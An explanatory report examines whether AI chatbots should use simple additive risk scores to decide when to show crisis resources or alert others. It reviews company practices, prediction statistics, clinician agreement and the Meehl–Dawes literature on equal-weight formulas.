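# Should AI assistants use simple additive risk scores to decide when to intervene on a user's wellbeing?

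## Risk scores and how assistants respond to distress today

To build an additive risk score, a designer lists observable warning signs, gives each a fixed number of points and picks a cut-off. Anyone can then add up the points for the signs present and act if the total is high enough. Doctors and nurses use such scores to decide which patients need urgent attention. An AI assistant (a chatbot built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) could use one to decide when a user's messages call for more than an ordinary reply, perhaps a helpline link or an alert to a relative.

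Millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots for mental health support, some of them during a crisis, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI. An assistant has to decide when to intervene, and it can err by giving crisis hotline numbers to novelists and medical students or by carrying on a normal conversation with someone who needs help. In this report, the trigger is the rule or model that makes this decision, and the intervention is what the assistant does as a result. A simple score is one possible trigger, and there are two main alternatives.

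### Three ways to combine signs

Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of what clinicians look for includes five signs that a user might show in a conversation: feeling like a burden, feeling cut off from other people, a recent upheaval, a past suicide attempt, and a suicide plan. With equal weights, each sign counts one point. If the assistant offers a helpline at three points, a user who has lost a job, feels isolated and feels like a burden would get one, but a user who mentions only a suicide plan would score one point and get no response to that risk.

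Almost anyone would want the second conversation to set something off. One repair is to give the signs different weights. In symbols, the score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each x is 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it is absent, and each w is that sign's weight. The trigger fires when S reaches the threshold. If a plan counts four points, a past attempt three and the other signs one each, and the threshold is four, the user with the plan now sets off the trigger and the user with three milder signs does not. A designer can choose such weights by hand or estimate them from past cases whose outcomes are known, which gives fitted weights. The other repair keeps the equal weights and adds an exception: a plan is an overriding sign, enough for action alone, whatever the total.

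Whatever weights the designer picks, each sign in an additive score always contributes the same amount. A past suicide attempt adds its three points whether or not the user also has a plan, and whether it happened last month or thirty years ago, unless the designer makes recency a separate sign. This rigidity is the usual complaint against such scores, but it also makes them simple enough to check by hand.

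The first alternative to an additive score is a learned classifier. Developers collect messages or conversations, have people label them (say, "possible suicidal thoughts" or "neither"), and train a model to reproduce the labels. The model learns which features of the text go with each label without anyone writing down a list of signs, and it can pick up combinations that no one would have thought of. It usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each new message, and developers still have to set a threshold for that number.

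The second alternative is to judge the evidence as a whole. In clinical risk assessment, as Saltz and Leibowicz describe it, a clinician weighs language, circumstances and history together, often using a structured interview such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to keep severity levels consistent between clinicians. The machine version is an LLM judge, a language model with written instructions to read a conversation and rate it. An assistant that detects distress and changes its reply also uses this kind of judgment, but without a separate rating step.

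The three methods can easily be combined. A nurse fills in the risk score on a hospital ward, but in a chat, software has to decide whether "I'm so done" expresses hopelessness or is a remark about homework, and only a classifier or a language model can do that at all well. An additive score in an assistant would therefore only combine these judgments, and any mistakes in them would carry over into the total.

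### Measuring a trigger

Suppose a trigger runs on 1,000 conversations, and careful reviewers later decide which were true cases, meaning that what the trigger is meant to detect was present. The numbers below are invented.

| | True cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of conversations that are true cases, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the trigger flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%, with the other four missed. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the trigger does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%, and the remaining 49 are false alarms. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, here 16 of 65, or about 25%, so a trigger with 95% specificity can still be wrong about three of every four conversations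 it flags.

That last figure depends heavily on the base rate. Spread the same 20 true cases over 10,000 conversations and leave sensitivity and specificity as they were. The trigger still catches 16, but it now raises 499 false alarms, and positive predictive value drops to about 3%. The general formula, with b for the base rate, is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)).

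The threshold is the score or probability at which the intervention starts. Lowering it from three signs to two would catch some of the four misses and add to the 49 false alarms. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better signs or a better way of combining them.

Calibration is a separate property that matters only when a system gives probabilities. If the system had given each of the 65 flagged conversations a 25% chance of being a true case, it would have been well calibrated for that group, because about a quarter of them were true cases. If it had given them a 90% chance, it might still have ranked the conversations in the right order, but anyone who trusted the number would overreact.

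### From the reply to the outside world

An assistant's first layer of protection is its own reply. Anthropic said in December 2025 that it trains Claude with reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate answers, and adds guidance on sensitive conversations to the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a chat begins. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, then its newest large model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk. Over longer conversations the figure was 86%, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. In June 2026, however, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled talk of suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the system prompt had largely fixed them. When an assistant relies on the model's own judgment to decide when to intervene, its behavior can change with every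 release, so someone has to test it again each time.

In September 2025, OpenAI said it was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. The company says these models apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025).

The second layer is a separate detector. Anthropic's is a good example because the company has published more about it than most. Anthropic describes this classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai. When it finds a moment at which "further resources could be beneficial", a banner points the user to a helpline, using listings from ThroughLine, an organisation that keeps a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries. Anthropic's help page, *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, adds that the banner comes from this system and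 not from Claude, that the user can dismiss it, and that using or ignoring the resources does not affect the account. The banner may now also offer a short safety plan, a personal list of warning signs, coping steps and people to contact, which the user makes on the website of the non-profit Koko. Neither Koko nor the helplines receive the conversation.

What the system is meant to detect affects any comparison with a risk score. Under Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm, the system should also respond when a user asks how to help someone else or works on fiction with significant themes of suicide. Showing the banner to a novelist working on such fiction is therefore not a false alarm by Anthropic's definition, although the novelist may well consider it one. Anthropic says openly that it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone. That seems a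 sensible trade-off for a banner that requires only one click from the user.

The banner also does not reappear for about two hours after it is shown. On that description, if a short story set it off at noon and the same writer disclosed a plan at one o'clock, the writer would have only Claude's reply to rely on. An oversensitive trigger can therefore cause a false alarm that keeps the banner from appearing later, when it is needed.

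Outside tests support the basic account. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that Claude surfaced crisis resources when testers posing as teenagers signalled self-harm, and that it kept to its position when they pushed back. The evaluation group Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. It reported in August 2026 that, apart from the resource banners, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the developer interface. If that is right, the banners are the main safety measure the apps add.

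The last steps are human review and outside contact, which fewer companies take. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that staff reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others and might refer an imminent threat to the police, but that the company was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. OpenAI has since added alerts to parents of linked teenage accounts and, in May 2026, an optional feature called Trusted Contact, through which reviewers can notify a person whom an adult user has chosen. Anthropic's protocol does not describe the banner as leading to any human review. It mentions internal procedures for concerns that arrive by other routes, such as a report from a third party, in which the company assesses how specific and how imminent the risk is.

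### The Partnership on AI's survey of companies

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six developers as of February 2026. The comparison was preparation for a March workshop at OpenAI's offices, attended by more than 50 people from AI companies, clinical practice, research and advocacy. The table summarizes their findings and adds OpenAI's own account of its classifiers.

| Developer | Stated response | Public account of detection |
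|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Crisis banner | Suicide and self-harm classifier |
| DeepSeek | None in its terms of use | None |
| Google (Gemini) | Crisis resources in place of further conversation | Safety filter for prompts with a high probability of self-harm |
| Meta (Llama) | Blocking or banners, if the developer using the model turns them on | Llama Guard, a safety model with a self-harm category |
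| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Empathic reply, grounding exercises, hotline access | Classifiers, with no published rule |
| xAI (Grok) | Crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent | None listed |

Nearly all the developers provide crisis resources, but they differ on what else the assistant should do. Their approaches range from holding a supportive conversation to refusing to continue and giving a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz are wary of refusing, because ending a conversation during a crisis may itself do harm.

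Assistants do not always behave as their published policies describe. When Saltz and Leibowicz asked Gemini about self-harm in February 2026, it offered coping exercises and support services, which does not look like a redirect that ends the conversation. Either the filter did not flag the query or the policy page was out of date. Google has since announced a redesigned "Help is available" feature for conversations that indicate a potential crisis, KQED reported in *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

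Partnership on AI's June 2026 follow-up, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, sorts company practice into six common types of intervention. Responses in use include hotline referrals and therapeutic techniques such as grounding. The report also warns that any assessment has low power to predict real-world suicide and self-harm. This limit applies to triggers based on classifiers and language models as much as to those based on additive scores.

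### What companies disclose about combining signs

No assistant is publicly known to use a simple additive score. Developers who name their method describe a learned classifier or the model's own reading of the conversation. OpenAI's 2026 safety summaries are notes that carry warning signs from one chat into later ones. A trained model weighs those signs too, and OpenAI mentions no points or totals.

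In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that some content got past its blocks because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and said it was tuning the thresholds. This combination of a severity estimate and a cut-off is the nearest thing to a score in these documents. But the passage is about blocking content rather than offering help, and a learned classifier needs a cut-off just as a points system does, so the thresholds don't show that OpenAI uses an additive score.

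Saltz and Leibowicz add that all the companies they discuss have at least a filter that reacts to words or phrases about suicide in a single message. This is closer to a list of overriding signs than to a score, because one match triggers the filter and nothing is added up across messages. Such a filter will tend to miss a user whose distress shows in small signs over an hour, where an additive score might help.

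Companies could still be using a points system they haven't published, for instance in a checklist for human reviewers. They publish very little about how they detect distress. Anthropic's protocol gives no threshold or error rates for its detector. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), which covers the chatbot Pi, explains what happens "if" such content "is detected" but not how detection works. Withholding some of these details is defensible, because users who fear a police visit or a forced hospital stay already hold back from disclosing suicidal thoughts, and a published list of signs would show them exactly what to leave out. Withholding error rates is harder to defend, because they would reveal much less.

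State law is pushing towards more disclosure, but not of the figures that matter most. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson counts nearly a dozen US states that now require companion chatbot operators to detect suicidal content and refer users to help. Several of them require "evidence-based methods" without defining the phrase, and Hanson finds little consensus on which signals predict best. Operators could therefore claim that an additive score, a classifier or an LLM judge qualifies.

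California's version (LegiScan, *CA SB243*) requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they follow, and it limits the reports to that kind of information. For the table of 1,000 conversations, the public would learn that there were 65 referrals, but not that 49 of them were false alarms or that the trigger had missed four people.

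## Deciding what the trigger should detect

Before choosing how to combine signs, a designer has to decide what the signs should indicate. A trigger can detect a state the conversation already shows, such as a stated suicide plan or the racing, grandiose talk of someone in a manic episode. It can also predict a later event, such as a suicide attempt or a death. These are different tasks, though people call both "detecting risk" and both could use the same messages.

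States and events need different labels. A reviewer can label a state by reading the conversation and judging whether the state is present, so a company can collect thousands of labels fairly quickly. To label an event, a company has to find out what happened to the user afterwards, which would mean linking accounts to medical or death records. Without that link, it couldn't tell whether a user who stopped writing had died or moved to another chatbot.

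### Recognizing distress and predicting suicide

Software can recognize explicit statements of distress very well. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested a filter made by their employer, the health company Verily. The filter is a language model instructed to find mental health crises in single messages. Measured against clinicians' labels on 1,800 simulated messages, it had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. On 794 messages from a dataset published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, sensitivity was 98% but specificity fell to 86%. The first test was easy because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright and the non-crisis messages dealt with things like appointments and insurance.

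Predicting a death from the same kind of statement is much harder. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies of about 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. It calculated how well the expression of suicidal thoughts performed as a test for later suicide.

| People studied | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
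|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 86% | 1.7% |
| Current and former psychiatric patients | 46% | 81% | 3.9% |
| Others (primary care, general population, military, prisons) | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |

The people in the last row are probably the most similar to the users of a general-purpose assistant. In those studies, nearly four in five people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment, and about 997 of every 1,000 who had expressed them did not die by suicide during the study. Results varied enormously between studies, so these averages are rough. Suicide plans were more strongly associated with later suicide than unspecified suicidal thoughts were (odds ratios of 8.5 and 3.2). This supports giving a plan extra weight, although only four studies measured plans.

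The more recent *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It covers a psychiatric service in Scotland where 76% of emergency patients reported suicidal thoughts. Of 3,045 patients assessed or referred, two died by suicide during the care that followed, and the positive predictive value of suicidal thoughts was 0.16%. Two deaths are too few to measure how strongly suicidal thoughts are associated with suicide, but they show that suicide was rare during that care, even among people whom doctors or the police had sent for urgent assessment.

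Suicide attempts are more common than deaths, and the evidence on them is somewhat better. *Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts* (Daray, Grendas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of the Columbia scale, which grades suicidal thoughts from 1 (a wish to be dead) to 5 (intent with a plan). The odds of a later non-fatal attempt were 46% higher for each extra point. If that increase is the same at every step, the odds at level 5 are about 4.5 times those at level 1. Only two of the studies looked at deaths.

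An assistant might be able to measure suicidal thoughts closer to a suicide than these studies did, since they often recorded such thoughts once and then followed people for years. Suicidal thoughts can come and go over short periods, and McHugh and colleagues leave open whether later measurements would predict suicide better. *Predicting short-term suicidal thoughts in adolescents using machine learning* gives some reason for optimism about short-term prediction. Its best model used daily reports from adolescents after a hospital stay to predict suicidal thoughts the next day, with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82%. But it predicted the return of thoughts that were common in a high-risk group, which is very different from predicting a death among millions of chatbot users.

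Saltz and Leibowicz call past suicide attempts and self-harm the most reliable indicators of future risk, but note that most AI systems have no access to this history. Hayward and colleagues are more pessimistic, citing a meta-analysis in which past attempts were no more strongly associated with suicide than suicidal thoughts were. On either view, chat messages give a designer little basis for predicting deaths.

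For most of what an assistant does, the user's current state is a better target than their future behavior. McHugh and colleagues argue that clinicians should keep asking about suicidal thoughts because patients who express them are making "important communications about their inner world and level of psychological distress". Such distress is reason enough to show someone a helpline link. Contacting another person is harder to justify without some claim about what the user may do next. OpenAI notifies a user's Trusted Contact when reviewers find that talk of self-harm may indicate "a serious safety concern". That phrase could mean severe distress now or a likely attempt soon, and a reviewer might see evidence of one but not the other.

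The choice of target also affects whether an additive score is useful. If the target is a stated suicide plan, the assistant only has to detect that statement, so there are no separate signs to add up. A score is useful when the assistant has to infer the user's state from weaker signs, as when a user sounds hopeless and isolated but never mentions suicide.

### Message, conversation or user

The designer also has to choose whether each label and decision applies to a single message, a whole conversation or a user over some period. This choice of unit changes how common the target is, as the estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) show.

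| Area | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania emergencies | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user shares are higher because a user is counted if even one of their messages qualifies. In the suicide row, the definitions also differ. The message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure does not, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. The rows can't be added up because the three areas overlap.

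OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also says that its system has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of these rare conversations, but it doesn't say whether the published shares correct for them. Its February and May 2026 updates gave no new shares, though the February one, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the October share of 0.15% still applied, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

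A message trigger is the simplest to build and can act at once, but it has no context. "I've given the dog to my sister" is ordinary news on its own but could be a farewell after an hour of hopeless talk. When OpenAI trained ChatGPT to make more use of earlier parts of a long conversation, safe responses in its suicide and self-harm tests improved by 50%. The improvement was 39% in tests that spread the signs over several conversations. These figures suggest that single messages leave out a lot, but they don't show how many more users a trigger would find, because OpenAI doesn't give the starting levels and the tests measured replies to deliberately difficult cases.

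Some problems develop too slowly to show in a single conversation. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes users whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions, some for a few hours and others for weeks or months. Following a user over time would help with such cases, but it means storing very sensitive information that goes out of date. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries only for a limited time. An additive score needs a similar limit, because a total that never resets will eventually flag anyone who talks about their feelings often enough.

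### Targets beyond suicide

Delusion and mania can be treated as states, although a reviewer has less evidence for them than for a stated suicide plan. OpenAI gives the example of a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, which is easy to label. A user who says that a former partner is following them could be deluded or in danger, and the text may not show which. Mania is partly a change from how someone usually behaves, so a reviewer who sees only one excited conversation may be unable to tell mania from a good mood.

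Eating disorders are not one of OpenAI's three areas, but Nelson and colleagues included 100 simulated messages about eating-disorder behaviors in their test. They also ran general-purpose filters on their messages, and OpenAI's moderation model caught fewer than 10% of those in its worst category. That model was not built for every category in the test, so a designer can't assume that a general safety filter covers eating disorders. The signs can also be ambiguous on their own. Many people ask how to lose weight quickly, but the question is more worrying if the same user has described hiding meals from their family.

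Emotional reliance is the hardest of these targets to define. OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening could be avoiding their friends or could have none nearby, and no agreed event, comparable to a suicide attempt or a death, would later show which was true. Researchers can measure loneliness or hours of use, but neither is the same as harmful reliance.

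People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much the early evidence showed. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), published by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to MIT Media Lab's copy of the article on ChatGPT and delusions, some employees considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, and the company did not act on the suggestion for months.

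Without an outcome, every way of combining signs has a problem, though not the same one:

- Fitted weights need something to fit. The designer can use reviewers' labels instead of an outcome, but the weights will then reproduce the reviewers' idea of reliance. If reviewers think long sessions are unhealthy, long sessions will get a high weight whether or not they harm anyone.
- A learned classifier has the same difficulty, and it is harder to notice because nobody can read the weights. An accuracy of 95% would mean that it agreed with the reviewers 95% of the time.
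- An LLM judge can run without any labels, since its instructions contain the definition. Checking whether its ratings are right still requires a standard, and people will usually supply that too.
- Equal weights need no outcome data, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes recommended them partly for situations where no one can measure the outcome. The designer still has to choose the signs and the cut-off, and those choices decide who counts as reliant.

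Agreement between human and model labels is useful, but it doesn't settle what the trigger should detect. For a 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic revised its definitions and prompts until human and Claude labels agreed more than 80% of the time. This made the labels more consistent, but a consistent label can still describe something harmless. Similarly, an updated GPT-5 scored 97%, up from 50%, on OpenAI's tests of how it responds to users' reliance on it. That score measures compliance with OpenAI's own guidelines and doesn't measure whether any user became less isolated.

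### How far clinicians agree

If clinicians' labels have to stand in for outcomes, it matters how much clinicians agree. OpenAI reports 71–77% agreement among the experts who reviewed ChatGPT's responses in its three areas. Those experts judged whether a response was desirable, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement about a user's state. Two clinicians can agree that a user is suicidal but disagree about whether the assistant should first have given a phone number or asked a question.

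The percentage also looks better than it is, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two raters each call half the responses desirable, chance agreement is 50%, and 71–77% agreement gives a kappa of 0.42–0.54. If each calls 80% desirable, chance agreement is 68% and kappa falls to 0.09–0.28. OpenAI doesn't publish the share of responses its raters called desirable, so outsiders can't tell which range is closer.

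In other studies, agreement among people rating responses varied. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model responses on eight factors. Their reliability was only 0.09–0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some were consistently stricter than others. Adding more raters would average out these differences but wouldn't show who was right. Raters agreed more on concrete questions in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), where agreement was 0.64 on whether a response directly recognized the risk and 0.82 on whether it gave a specific resource. Clinicians who shared a detailed rubric in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) were also generally consistent.

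The few agreement figures on users' states are much higher. Two clinicians in Nelson and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.99 on whether a message showed a crisis, although most of the messages were explicit. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists sorted posts into four levels of suicide risk, with kappas of about 0.94–0.96 (weighted so that large disagreements lower the figure much more than small ones). They never differed by more than one level, but all three labelled only 20 posts, and one psychiatrist alone labelled the other 496.

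Clinicians probably agree more about what a user has said than about how an assistant should reply. None of these studies shows that clinicians agree on long, ambiguous conversations, where a trigger most needs good labels. Existing labels can also be wrong. When Nelson and colleagues' clinicians checked the 794 NVIDIA messages, they reversed 55 of the labels, or about 7%.

### A worked specification

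A designer can settle most of these questions by writing down what the trigger should detect before choosing a method. Here is an example for a helpline notice.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Target | The user expresses a current wish to be dead or current thoughts of suicide, directly or by clear implication |
| Unit | The conversation, judged again after each user message |
| Time window | The last 24 hours of that conversation, with no use of earlier chats |
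| Label | Two clinicians independently answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and a third settles disagreements |
| Intended response | The assistant acknowledges what the user said and asks about it, and the app shows a helpline notice that the user can dismiss. The company contacts nobody |

The clinicians should read only the messages that the trigger had seen at that point, since a later disclosure would make earlier hints look obvious. They can answer "cannot tell" because users' intentions are often ambiguous, as Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* acknowledges. The company should keep the original answers after the third clinician has decided, so that it knows which kinds of conversation its reviewers disagree on. The 24-hour window is a judgment call, because a longer one would catch more slow declines but also keep flagging people who had recovered.

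This specification determines what counts as an error. A user who wishes they were dead on Monday night counts as a case even if they feel better on Tuesday. A novelist writing a suicide scene does not, although Anthropic's banner is meant to appear for some such writers. A user who asks only for recipes and dies by suicide six months later is not a missed case, because the conversation never showed what the trigger is meant to detect. The trigger could have a sensitivity of 99% and still do nothing for most of the users who go on to die by suicide, so the company shouldn't advertise it as predicting suicide.

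A trigger for alerting a relative would need a different specification. It would need a narrower target, such as a stated plan with intent to act on it soon. It would also need separate labels, because clinicians who agree that a user has suicidal thoughts may disagree about whether the user is in immediate danger.

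## Why equal weights can match or beat experts

Given the same facts about a person, a simple formula usually predicts what will happen at least as well as an expert does, often even when every fact counts the same. Psychologists have been comparing the two for more than 70 years. Their findings matter to a designer who has a target and a list of signs and is considering asking an experienced clinician how to weigh them.

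### Experts against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts and forms an opinion. In statistical (or mechanical) prediction, a fixed rule turns the facts into a prediction, so the same facts always give the same answer. By 1954, about 20 studies had compared the two, and the statistical method did as well or better in every one, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

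*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes an early comparison by the psychologist Ted Sarbin, who predicted students' college grades from two numbers, their high school class rank and entrance test score. Clinical psychologists had both numbers and much more information about the students, but their predictions were less accurate.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in 6–16%. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of 136 studies favored the clinician.

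In many of these studies, neither the experts nor the formulas clearly did better. A tie favors the formula for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, because no team of clinicians could read all the conversations. A hospital choosing between a psychiatrist and a checklist might instead see a tie as a reason to keep the psychiatrist.

A later meta-analysis, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), covered hiring and university admissions, where experts usually know the job or the course well. Predictions were still consistently worse when the experts combined the data in their heads instead of using a formula. For job performance, using a formula improved prediction by more than 50%.

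Most formulas in this literature had fitted weights, so their success doesn't show that giving every sign one point also works. The case for equal weights comes mainly from Robyn Dawes.

### Dawes's admissions study

Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) calls a formula "proper" if its weights come from fitting it to data and "improper" if they come from anywhere else, such as intuition, a random draw or setting them all equal. Its main example concerns 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom faculty rated in 1969 on a five-point scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". Dawes tried to predict those ratings from the students' scores on a standard graduate entrance exam, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges, all of which the department knew when it admitted them.

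Accuracy here is the correlation between the predictions and the later faculty ratings, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The admissions committee's ratings of the applicants reached .19. Fitted weights, estimated on half the students and tested on the others, reached .38, and equal weights reached .48. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in faculty ratings that the method explained, which was about 4% for the committee, 14% for the fitted weights and 23% for the equal weights.

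The committee's result is much weaker evidence than the other two. Because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. With so few students, a correlation of .19 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.24 to .56, so the committee could have been as good as the formula. The committee had also selected these students itself, so applicants it rated badly were not in the sample. This reduces the variation in its ratings and tends to lower their correlation with later outcomes.

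Dawes also tabulated four other comparisons from earlier work with Bernard Corrigan, so the case doesn't rest on those 23 students alone. The numbers are correlations with the outcome.

| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
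| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | Not given | .97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every row. They beat fitted weights in three of the four rows that allow the comparison, although two of those rows use the same 90 students and so aren't independent. The exception is the first row, where fitted weights explained 21% of the variance and equal weights 12%.

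Dawes checked individual results because averages could hide a few very accurate judges. Of the 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis using a personality test, five did better than equal weights and none did better than fitted weights. None of the 80 Illinois students who predicted grades did better than equal weights.

### Choosing signs and combining them

Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and reading signs but bad at combining them. For example, in a study of Hodgkin's disease by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, rated what they saw on several scales and then rated overall severity. The overall rating had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A statistical model that used the doctors' separate ratings did predict survival, so the doctors had seen the relevant features but lost the information when they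 combined them.

The table's second column gives more evidence of the same weakness. To build a model of a judge, a researcher collects many of the judge's predictions and finds the weights that best reproduce them. The researcher doesn't use the real outcomes, so the model captures only how the judge weighs the evidence on average. Yet in every row, these models predicted the outcomes better than the judges they imitated. When Lewis Goldberg compared each of the 29 clinical psychologists with a model of that psychologist, the model predicted better in 26 cases.

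The usual explanation is that the model is more consistent than the judge. Judges rate the same file differently on different days, for example when they are tired or have just seen an unusually bad case. The model always applies the same weights, so it keeps the judge's general policy and removes this variation.

Dawes found one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, and models of their judgments classified 72% correctly. When Goldberg corrected some badly skewed financial ratios and reanalyzed the data, the models beat 72% of the officers. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

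Dawes and Corrigan then tested whether the judges' weights reflected any expertise. For each data set, they built 10,000 formulas with random weights but kept the direction of each variable, so that better exam scores always counted in an applicant's favor. On average, these formulas did about as well as the models of the judges. The judges' useful knowledge was apparently which variables mattered and in which direction. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that people who can choose the right variables only need to know how to add them up.

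That division of labor suits an assistant quite well because clinicians can choose the signs, a language model can identify them in the conversation, and a fixed sum can combine them. However, the evidence of poor combining comes from people, and a language model might combine signs more consistently than they do.

### Why the exact weights matter so little

Some arithmetic helps explain why random weights work at all. Suppose k signs and the outcome are standardized to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Assume that each sign has correlation v with the outcome and that every pair of signs has correlation r. The score is the sum of the signs.

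The covariance of that sum with the outcome is the sum of the separate correlations, Σv. The variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)r, because each of the k signs contributes 1 and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes r. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the outcome's standard deviation is 1, so

correlation of the equal-weight score with the outcome = Σv / √(k + k(k − 1)r).

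If three signs correlate .4, .3 and .2 with the outcome and .3 with each other, their equally weighted sum has a correlation of .9/√4.8, or about .41, with the outcome. The best possible weights are about .33, .19 and .04, so the first sign should count more than seven times as much as the third. Someone who knew those weights exactly would get a correlation of .44, only .03 higher than with equal weights.

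*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) explains why equal weights lose so little accuracy. If a standardized sign has the wrong weight, the share of variance lost is the square of the error, so a weight that is off by .1 loses only 1% of the variance. When the signs are unrelated to each other, the losses add up. With r at 0 in the example, the best weights are the correlations themselves, .4, .3 and .2. Using .3 for all three makes two errors of .1, and the variance explained falls from 29% to 27%.

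Wainer states this as a theorem. If the true weights of k unrelated signs are spread evenly between .25 and .75, then setting them all to .5 loses, on average, k/48 of the variance, or about 6% for three signs. (The paper prints k/96, an arithmetic slip. The variance of a uniform distribution of width .5 is .5²/12, or 1/48.)

The theorem applies to unusually strong signs. A sign that is uncorrelated with the others and has a weight in that range explains 27% of the variance on average, so four of them would explain more than 100%. Signs in a conversation are probably far weaker, so a small absolute loss from equal weights could be a large share of the variance the score can explain. The squared-error argument still holds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that weights never matter.

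### Small samples and large ones

Fitted weights are estimated from a sample, and in a small sample a few unusual cases can pull a weight far from its true value. The formula then predicts less accurately for new people. Equal weights avoid this error because they aren't estimated from the data, although the true weights would always predict better if the designer knew them exactly.

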